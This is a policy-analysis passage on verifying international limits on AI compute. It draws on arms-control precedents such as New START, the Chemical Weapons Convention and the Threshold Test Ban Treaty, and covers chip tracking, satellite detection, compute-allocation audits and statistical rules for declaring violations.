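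Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first year and exchanged 1,800 notifications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By October of the second year, the United States had made 14 inspections that year and Russia 12 (*New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*). The two sides had made 328 in total when they paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus (PBS, *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*).

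New START inspections never resumed. The United States and Russia began discussing a restart in mid-2021 but did not reach agreement, and Russia barred inspections in August 2022, citing trouble getting its own inspectors into American sites (Arms Control Association, *Russia Suspends New START*). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. That June, the United States stopped sending Russia its notifications about missiles and launchers (The Washington Times, 2023). The treaty expired in February 2026.

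The loss of inspections affected some numbers much more than others. The Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future* judged that each side could still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers fairly confidently by satellite and other national means, but would become less sure about warheads. That is roughly what happened, as the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (January 2025) could not establish whether Russia had kept to 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the news story *State Dept: Russia May Have Exceeded Warhead Limits*, the department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the limit by much, but thought it had probably been close to the limit for most of the year and might have gone over.

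If a compute treaty lost its inspectors, the parties would probably end up in a similar position, with a good count of the large buildings and growing doubt about what was inside them. The doubt would grow much faster because stocks of chips change much faster than nuclear arsenals.

### Counting without seeing secrets

New START let inspectors count warheads without seeing them. Hosts could cover the warheads as long as the number underneath was evident, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

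Counting chips is not very intrusive, because an inspector can read serial numbers without logging in to anything. Developers care most about keeping their models, data and code secret, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that any verification system should protect these. Checking what the chips are computing is more invasive, but a cap on holdings doesn't require it.

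Inspectors could still learn sensitive information from the layout of the network, the cooling design or a customer's name on a cage. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for this problem, known as managed access. Hosts may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and may ask inspectors to choose a random selection of buildings instead of seeing them all. Data centres could adopt most of these rules unchanged, but hosts would have to leave servers visible enough for inspectors to tell accelerators from ordinary processors.

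A rival or an enemy who stole the register would learn exactly where the chips are. To avoid handing it over, a developer could instead file a hash of each entry, which is a short string calculated from the entry and a random number. Nobody can work back from the hash to the entry, and the developer can't alter the entry later without changing the hash. The inspectors would pick 300 hashes at random, and the developer would reveal only those entries. The treaty body would then know the total number of chips and the details of 300.

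### Chips that report their own location

A chip that can sign messages can also help show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres by cable. The chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away and would need at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip. Slow equipment can only make the chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't show that it has moved.

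This method gives only an imprecise location and requires the chip to be online. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the method would take two to four years to get ready. If existing chips aren't secure enough, a new design would take at least two years to develop, and more than another year to make up a large share of the chips in use. Adding a secure processor beside existing chips, in a case that reveals or resists tampering, might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another year for production and fitting, but someone would first have to find every chip and get access to it.

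Export controls depend mostly on which country a chip is in. A cap on holdings depends more on how many chips there are, and regular signed replies from the chips would help with that too. If 500 of Alder's chips stopped replying, inspectors would know which rack positions to visit. The replies wouldn't reveal a chip that had never been registered, though.

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (specialist providers of rented AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool assesses location from server data and communication delays. It covers over 100,000 GPUs, probably around 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia will also continue to check chips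 at customers' sites after delivery.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that a program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program works on the H100's generation and the two after it, but only the newer two have cryptographic proof that the hardware is authentic. Nvidia has not disclosed when the requirement takes effect or exactly how audits will establish location. A treaty body would hesitate to rely on a system run by the company that sells the chips, and China would presumably refuse.

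### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require something similar for exported chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to pass the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported that the committee's version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. But the company had introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence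 in 2025, and its decision later in November to make foreign neoclouds use it makes Foster's account easier to believe.

A bill in the US Congress would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

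Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found two weaknesses in the March text. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and "periodic" audits would satisfy it. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection to periodic audits is sound. An owner who can predict the audit date can choose what is in the building that day, which makes the sampling formula useless.

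The act would leave a much larger gap for anyone enforcing a cap because it covers only exports. About three-quarters of the world's AI computing power was in the United States in early 2025, according to Epoch AI's survey.

### What satellites can find

Inspectors can be far less confident about undeclared sites. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them. Detection is much less reliable below that size.

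The figure comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. The classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a change at about that size. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and cooling towers and large water-cooled plants only become economic above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI site could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller sites give off less heat and are harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial property.

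Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this proves little, since the number comes from a single piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and a government hiding its data centres would be harder to catch than the owners in Clymer's sample. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e in that case.

False alarms are another difficulty. In a country with 50,000 large industrial buildings and three undeclared AI sites, a classifier that found all three sites but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other buildings would list about 500 suspected sites. Satellite images are therefore most useful for deciding where to look next. Scher and Thiergart add that the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, which accounted for more than 80 per cent of data-centre power use when they wrote.

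The conversion from power to H100e also changes as chips become more efficient. By Epoch AI's power figures, 10 megawatts of computing equipment supports about 6,900 H100e if the chips are H100s and 12,100 if they are GB200s. Scher and Thiergart cite growth of about 1.6 times a year in performance per watt. If that continued for three years, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 50,000 H100e without becoming easier to see.

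Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the cap. An undetected site of 10,000 H100e is only 1 per cent of a holdings limit of one million. But at 8 bits and 50 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about 28 hours. Satellite imagery is not a realistic way to enforce that draft's limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters.

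### Electricity records and public documents

Data centres use a lot of electricity at a steady rate, so a utility's records can reveal sites that look ordinary from above. But the records don't show what the electricity is for, and smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide in 2023. The United States alone also had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a total capacity of about 10 gigawatts.

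A government can collect power records at home, but a rival can't see them without the utility's cooperation. They are still worth having, because combining them with satellite imagery leaves fewer sites undetected. If satellites miss 20 per cent of large sites, power records miss half, and the misses are independent, 10 per cent escape both. The misses may not be independent, because both methods work worse on small sites. A site that one method misses is therefore more likely to escape the other.

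Permits, company documents and news reports provide some of the remaining information. Epoch AI used them with satellite images to locate sites holding 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It looked only for large, visible sites, so the other 85 per cent is mostly compute that nobody has tried to map publicly.

### Whistleblowers

A data centre needs builders, technicians and suppliers, and any of them could report it. The sampling formula also applies to people. If each of 300 people who knew about a secret site had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. But a government would try to choose people who were less likely to talk, and their decisions may not be independent, because the same fear could keep all of them silent. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as close to ready for use, but consider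 their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

Rewards might make people more likely to report undeclared sites. In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting channel and 60 days to open an investigation into each credible report. The bill would also protect employees from retaliation. A treaty body would find it hard to give the same protection to someone in a country whose government was running the secret site.

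### Challenge inspections

A tip or a suspicious image is useful only if someone can inspect the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and inspectors must get access to the area within 108 hours of arriving in the country.

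No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, although the United States has formally accused Russia and Iran, among others, of violating it. Several things seem to have deterred governments. The accuser has to present evidence, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim vindication, even if it used the 108 hours to clean up. The accused may also demand an inspection in return. Governments can instead hold quieter consultations under the same article. The longer nobody uses challenge inspections, the more hostile the first request will look.

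In 1993, the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites in North Korea after its plutonium measurements failed to match the country's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never saw the sites, but the refusal suggested that the declaration was inaccurate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right.

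A yearly quota of inspections would probably work better than a right to inspect only after making an accusation. Neither side took offence at New START's inspections, because both expected 18 a year. A compute treaty could let each party pick, say, ten undeclared buildings a year without giving reasons. Most would be warehouses or factories, so finding nothing would embarrass nobody. Random picks would be very unlikely to find any particular site, but parties could choose buildings they suspected because of satellite images or informants, without having to say so.

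In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections. If approval requires consensus, as the Council's policy decisions do, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is much safer because an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

### Two ways of combining the layers

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, another uses devices that intercept data passing between chips, and a third uses sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six. Satellite images and public information would only supplement these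 layers.

If six layers were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of failure, all six would fail together less than 2 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues call them "largely independent", but this may overstate the independence of the three that depend on people, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can presumably coach the same employees for interviews.

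Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, register them, count them at declared sites and watch them with cameras, adding location checks when the technology is ready. They would also use intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres, but doubt that verification could rely heavily on this. They think it may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. That is five times Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, largely because Scher and Thiergart assume that a well-funded government is trying to hide the site.

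| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips on site | under 1 year | not a separate layer |
| Joint monitoring of gates | under 2 years | not a separate layer |
| Location checks by timed signals | 2–4 years | not a separate layer |
| Tamper-evident chips or cases | 1–5 years | an open research problem |
| Satellite images | under 1 year | a supplement |
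| Whistleblower programmes | likely to be effective | nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |

Part of the difference comes from what each group wants to verify. Baker and colleagues mostly want to verify which models, data and code a developer uses, and counting chips reveals little about that. Scher and Thiergart's first goal is to find out where the chips are, which a cap on holdings requires. Their estimate of under a year for counting chips looks plausible for that purpose, because counting requires inspectors, a list and permission to enter, though the permission could take much longer to negotiate.

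Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about hardware that would monitor chips from the outside. They thought a secure processor sealed in a case with the chip could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues give no date, and warn that it will probably remain possible to circumvent technical layers until research advances substantially. Their caution has held up better so far. Two years after Scher and Thiergart wrote, the most prominent system in use is Nvidia's, which relies on software that customers install on their own servers.

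## Auditing a cap on how compute is used

A share cap limits the fraction of Alder's compute that goes to AI research, so even a complete count of its chips would not show whether it was complying. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal set such a limit indirectly, by setting minimum shares for other uses. In November the group proposed capping research directly and described the accounts that such a cap would need.

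Under verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), as Lifland (2026) defines the term in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, a developer regularly reports how it uses its compute and a third-party auditor checks the report. The auditor has to confirm that the developer uses the compute the auditor can see as claimed, and that the developer isn't running any other compute out of sight. A share cap therefore still requires counting chips. Lifland's best guess is that nearly all proposals for slowing AI development need both a verified inventory and a verified allocation.

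Declared compute can be checked against accelerator holdings with simple arithmetic. A developer with a million H100e has 336 million H100e-hours to account for every fortnight. If it reports 7 per cent of them as idle, its job logs should add up to about 312.5 million. If they add up to only 300 million, the missing hours are equivalent to about 37,000 H100s running around the clock.

### From job logs to a published share

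*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week after Lifland's post, sets out the procedure. The developer first logs every job on its chips, recording the chip type, time window and chip-hours. For a research job, the log also names the owner, code and datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents it started. For customer inference, the log includes the customer's key, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the output is later used in training. Inference for the company's own staff must be linked to any research jobs it launched, because an AI agent that starts as a coding assistant can end up running experiments.

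Many large companies already log computing by project, according to CSET, which wants developers, governments and universities to agree on common standards for doing so. But existing logs can lack essential details. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a statistics page for one of its clusters, lists 810,100 GPU-hours for the year to date. The cluster's accounting software records that a job used a GPU but not which model, so nobody can convert those hours exactly into H100e-hours.

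Once the developer has converted its chip-hours into one unit, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and the internal inference that supports either. The developer then estimates its idle compute, which covers spares, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

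Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks, along with the conversion ratios, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The report would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. The table shows their example of a disclosure before and after a developer moves compute away from research.

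| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used in training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share that would count toward a cap falls from 66 to 20 per cent, because customer inference counts as capabilities work if the developer trains on the output.

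### A 15 per cent cap and a 6 per cent error

Larsen and Dean (2026) have a lower cap in mind than the 20 per cent in the example. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

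A cruder calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research's share of compute from 66 to 15 per cent reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, by one of Epoch AI's estimates, so at that pace the cut would return research compute to its level of a year earlier. It would then grow as fast as before, since the developer can keep buying chips. This calculation ignores better algorithms and any research that AI systems do themselves, so the two estimates may agree only by coincidence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also argues that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose only modest ground, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute.

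It is less certain whether anyone could enforce the cap. The United Nations brief on verification lists the allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify today or in the near future. Dean and Larsen are more cautious. They consider their own baseline procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would gain so much by getting around it. But they argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant adversarial pressure.

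That figure is supported only by an argument about possible attacks and defences. It can't be checked against past results, because no developer is known to have gone through such an audit. The headline claim is also unclear about whether it means 6 per cent of all compute or of the reported share. In the first case, a developer that reports using 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities research could be using as much as 21 per cent. In the second, the true figure would be at most 15.9 per cent.

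Anybody can calculate how likely the random project descriptions are to include mislabelled research. If a tenth of the compute labelled "non-capabilities research" is really capabilities work, 30 random picks have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. In the "after" example, that tenth is only 1.1 per cent of the developer's total compute. But the check works only if the reader can recognise capabilities work from its description, and it covers only research that the developer has logged. Most of the 6 per cent presumably allows for hidden compute and for research that a company passes off as customer traffic.

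### How the denominator moves the share

A developer can also change its share without doing less research. Suppose a developer uses 14 million H100e-hours for capabilities research in a fortnight and 76 million for everything else, and leaves 10 million idle. It rents 20 million of the 76 million on short contracts at $3 an hour, while the rest of its compute costs $1.50 an hour. The research runs on GB200s and everything else runs on H100s.

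| Measure | Calculation (millions) | Research share |
|---|---|---|
| H100e-hours, all compute | 14 ÷ 100 | 14.0% |
| H100e-hours, idle compute left out | 14 ÷ 90 | 15.6% |
| H100e-hours, rented compute left out | 14 ÷ 80 | 17.5% |
| H100e-hours, both left out | 14 ÷ 70 | 20.0% |
| Dollars, all compute | 21 ÷ 180 | 11.7% |
| Chip-hours without conversion | 5.5 ÷ 91.5 | 6.0% |

The developer is under a 15 per cent cap by three of these measures and over it by the other three.

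Chip-hours without conversion are the wrong measure, because a developer could lower its measured research share by doing its research on the fastest chips. Dollars aren't much better, because the research share also depends on which chips are used. If the developer moved its research to the expensive rented chips and served customers on its own chips, the research share in dollars would double to 23.3 per cent, although the split in H100e-hours would stay the same.

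Leaving out rented compute would be even worse, because the developer could do all its research on rented chips and report a research share of zero. The denominator should include all the compute the developer uses, whoever owns it.

Whether to count idle compute in the total is a harder choice. Dean and Larsen's example counts it, which would let a fast-growing company lower its reported research share by including chips it has not yet installed. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69 per cent of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025. A company in that position could use nearly 22 per cent of its running chips for research and still report 15 per cent. Dividing by compute in use looks safer, and would raise the capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's "before" example from 66 to 71 per cent.

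Neither choice stops a developer from reporting some of its research as idle time. If the developer in the table relabelled 4 million of its research hours as idle, its share would fall to 10 per cent with idle compute in the denominator and 11.6 per cent without. An auditor could check reported idle time against power meter readings, because chips draw far more electricity when training than when idle.

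### Anthropic's share filing

The closest thing to a real disclosure of how compute is allocated is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27 per cent of that. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cost up to another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 per cent, for training, research and internal use.

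This happens to match the 66 per cent in Dean and Larsen's example, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's figure includes safety research and staff use of Claude for any purpose, some of which a VCAD would count as non-capabilities work. A VCAD would also count free users as customers, which could raise the serving share from 27 to 34 per cent. The filing also gives its figures in dollars, not compute.

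Spending became a less reliable measure of compute in the third quarter. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, more than in the first half of the year. About $5 billion went on short-term capacity, which Anthropic described as significantly more expensive than compute under its multi-year agreements. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per H100e-hour as the rest, that half of the spending would have bought only about a third of the compute.

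An analyst can't correct for this, because the filing leaves out gigawatts and the split between chip types. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost among training, research and serving. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company assigns capacity wherever it is most productive, so research and customers may well get different mixtures of chips. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud fees, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy bills, so the costs aren't all for chips.

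Other developers have published even less. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share sale, and its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, as Cape Fear Advisors recount in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, but those payments don't show what the chips were used for. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are parts of larger companies, which would have to separate the labs' costs from their other costs.

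Companies can count even a familiar quantity like revenue differently. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, when investors had been hearing a figure of about $70 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) attributes the higher figure to investors' adjusting it to match Anthropic's practice of counting sales through cloud partners, which OpenAI leaves out. This happened even though revenue has had accounting standards for decades, and there are none for "capabilities research". Comparing Anthropic's 27 per cent with another developer's serving share would mean little until both used the same unit, categories and rule for partner sales.

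### Overlap, relabelling and secrecy

The most basic objection to a share cap is that the categories overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, and it also improves the product. Lifland and colleagues conceded in August that most research is probably a mixture of safety and capabilities, and that a regulator would struggle to separate them. To deal with this, they would require companies to publish the safety work, so that a company that did capabilities research under that label would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. They would start with a minimum safety share of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it on capabilities.

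Dean and Larsen instead count all mixed work as capabilities work. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact line matters little as long as permitted work can't advance capabilities much. This rule is easier to audit than a judgement about the work's main purpose, but it would also restrict safety research that needs frontier models, since most such research probably has some effect on capabilities.

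Product work is harder to separate from research when a company outsources the research. A company could hire an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model, then log that use as customer inference and buy the data. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen allow training on customer traffic but count that traffic as capabilities work, so an auditor has to trace where the output went.

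Dean and Larsen accept that developers may relabel research. They regard misclassification and the use of outside compute as two of the most worrying attacks, because both can happen without an explicit lie. They recommend that every disclosure explicitly state that the company does not misclassify compute or use outside compute. They would publish this statement where falsehoods have consequences, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and later in financial disclosures or under direct regulation. A chief executive who had to sign it would probably want staff to check it first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already takes an interest in what companies tell investors about AI. In October its enforcement director promised action against inadequate disclosures, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus*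 (2026). Dean and Larsen still see a risk that executives will lie, or that staff will conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

The logs that would settle such disputes also contain secrets, including dataset names, links to code and signs of which experiments a company thinks deserve the most compute. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares the problem to the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could reassure a rival but also gave it a chance to spy. The article predicts the same conflict over AI, where each gain in assurance may expose valuable information.

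Under VCAD, only the auditor would see the logs, and the public would get percentages and a few project descriptions. Financial auditors already work this way. *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?* (Usvyatsky, 2026) describes how the accounting firm EY examined the private contracts behind Meta's data-centre venture in Louisiana, then told investors that it had checked the judgement about whether Meta controls the venture. Usvyatsky praised EY's note but criticised it for omitting the partners' decision-making roles, on which the judgement depended. Readers of a VCAD would also have to take some conclusions on trust.

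Some customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their conversations, so the log would show the amount of text for these customers but contain no transcript. An auditor could see that such a customer had used a million chip-hours, but not whether the customer was doing research for the developer.

The auditor would need extensive access, and the industry has shown some willingness to grant it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei's plan for slowing AI development begins by placing independent evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. It also warns that American courts could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal restriction on output. Companies could publish disclosures without agreeing on a cap, but a common cap would be much safer legally if a government imposed it.

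Access to logs may not be enough between hostile states. The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that overall figures, such as the split between training and inference, can't rule out covert AI development, and that verifiers need evidence about individual jobs. VCAD collects data on individual jobs, but the developer writes the database, so a state that controlled the developer could have it leave jobs out.

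### Risk thresholds before reallocation

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes postponing limits on research until they seem necessary. Governments would first define the threshold at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed it, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

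The first thing to measure would then be how much AI research machines can do, rather than how much compute the research takes. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish their progress toward automating this research, along with data on which research tasks AI can perform. They think companies can manage the commercial risk, because most leading developers in the United States and China probably understand the industry-level figures already. But they would keep this disclosure voluntary and legally require only information about risk management.

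This would spare companies a cap that may prove unnecessary, but it would make the later measurement harder. "The riskiest research" is a narrower category than capabilities research, so an auditor would have to make finer distinctions using the same logs. Rewarding companies for moving resources would also require measuring each company's starting share, and a company would gain by exaggerating how much risky research it did before the rewards began. If developers began keeping auditable logs only after crossing the threshold, nobody could check those starting shares. Lifland replies to proposals of this kind that even rules about safeguards need verified allocation, because a company could follow them on the compute that auditors see and ignore them elsewhere.

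## Deciding whether a developer is over the cap

Suppose a treaty caps each developer at 700,000 H100e. After settling the units, dates and ownership, a verifier estimates one developer's holdings at 658,000 H100e, with a standard error of 8 per cent, or about 52,600 H100e. The estimate is 42,000 H100e below the cap, or about 0.8 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed and the verifier knows nothing else about the developer, there is about a 21 per cent chance that the true figure is over the cap.

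The verifier still has to decide whether to accuse the developer. The treaty should set the rule for this decision before anyone sees the estimates, because a rule chosen afterwards will look like a choice about a particular company.

### False accusations and missed violations

The simplest rule, finding a violation whenever the estimate is above the cap, would falsely accuse a developer with exactly 700,000 H100e, the legal maximum, half the time. Requiring the estimate to exceed the cap by some tolerance reduces false accusations but misses more violations. The table shows the chance of each mistake at four tolerances. The tolerances are in multiples of the standard error at the cap, which is 56,000 H100e.

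| Estimate needed for a finding | Accused with 658,000 | Accused with 700,000 | Missed with 840,000 | Missed with 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 700,000 (no tolerance) | 21% | 50% | 2% | practically 0 |
| Over 756,000 (1 standard error) | 3% | 16% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Over 812,000 (2 standard errors) | 0.2% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| Over 868,000 (3 standard errors) | practically 0 | 0.1% | 66% | 5% |

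Changing the tolerance makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, while better measurement reduces both. With a standard error of 2 per cent, a tolerance of two standard errors would put the line at 728,000, and the verifier would almost never miss a developer with 840,000.

The verifier can set a different tolerance for each response. It could request delivery records when its estimate exceeds 700,000, call for a recount above 756,000, and issue a formal finding only above 812,000. A recount inconveniences an honest developer for a few days, whereas a false finding could seriously harm the developer and discredit the treaty.

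The treaty could also put the burden of proof on the developer, by requiring it to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is under the cap. The highest estimate that would pass is about 619,000 if the error is 8 per cent, and 678,000 if it is 2 per cent. The developer with an estimate of 658,000 would pass only with the smaller error, so it would have a good reason to open its records. Putting the burden on the developer seems fair when it controls the evidence, but less so when a landlord does.

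Repeated estimates help only if their errors are independent. With a tolerance of two standard errors, a developer that holds 840,000 H100e all year has a 34 per cent chance of escaping a finding in any one quarter, but only about a 1 per cent chance of escaping one in all four. If the error comes from a wrong conversion factor, it will be the same every quarter, and the chance of escaping all year stays at 34 per cent.

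### Errors that all declarants share

A wrong conversion factor matters much less for ranking developers than for deciding whether they are over the cap. Suppose the verifier estimates a second developer at 760,000 H100e. Both developers' estimates use the same factor to convert watts into H100e. That factor has a standard error of 8 per cent, and each estimate has a separate error of 2 per cent. There is a 22 per cent chance that the first developer is over the cap and a 17 per cent chance that the second is under it.

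Even so, the second developer almost certainly has more compute than the first, because a mistake in the shared factor would move both estimates in the same direction. If all the errors were independent, the ranking would have an 11 per cent chance of being wrong. Epoch AI similarly warns that its ownership ranges for two companies can overlap even when it is clear which company bought more, because both ranges include uncertainty about Nvidia's total chip sales.

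A verifier could therefore publish a reliable league table of developers without being able to prove that any of them had broken the cap.

### Kilotons from seismic waves

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground with yields above 150 kilotons. The two countries argued for more than a decade about a shared conversion factor.

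Verification had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons as the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. According to a Soviet negotiator's account, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the delegation left the number for the two leaders to settle. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on at least that much.

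Seismic stations around the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but they measured the size of the waves rather than kilotons. American analysts converted one into the other with a formula based on tests of known yield, mostly in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a version for large explosions. With a correction for the test site, it is:

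log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − site correction) − 4.95

The correction is necessary because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy, while the colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. American scientists saw this effect as early as 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

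The next table applies the formula to a magnitude of 6.2, about that of the largest Soviet tests after 1976.

| Site correction | Basis | Calculated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula unchanged | 631 kt |
| 0.20 | US government's choice in 1977 | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | One method, from the shape of the signal | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | Two other methods, from surface waves and travel times | 173 kt |

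The same reading could thus mean four times the limit or only slightly more than the limit.

### The charge of likely violations

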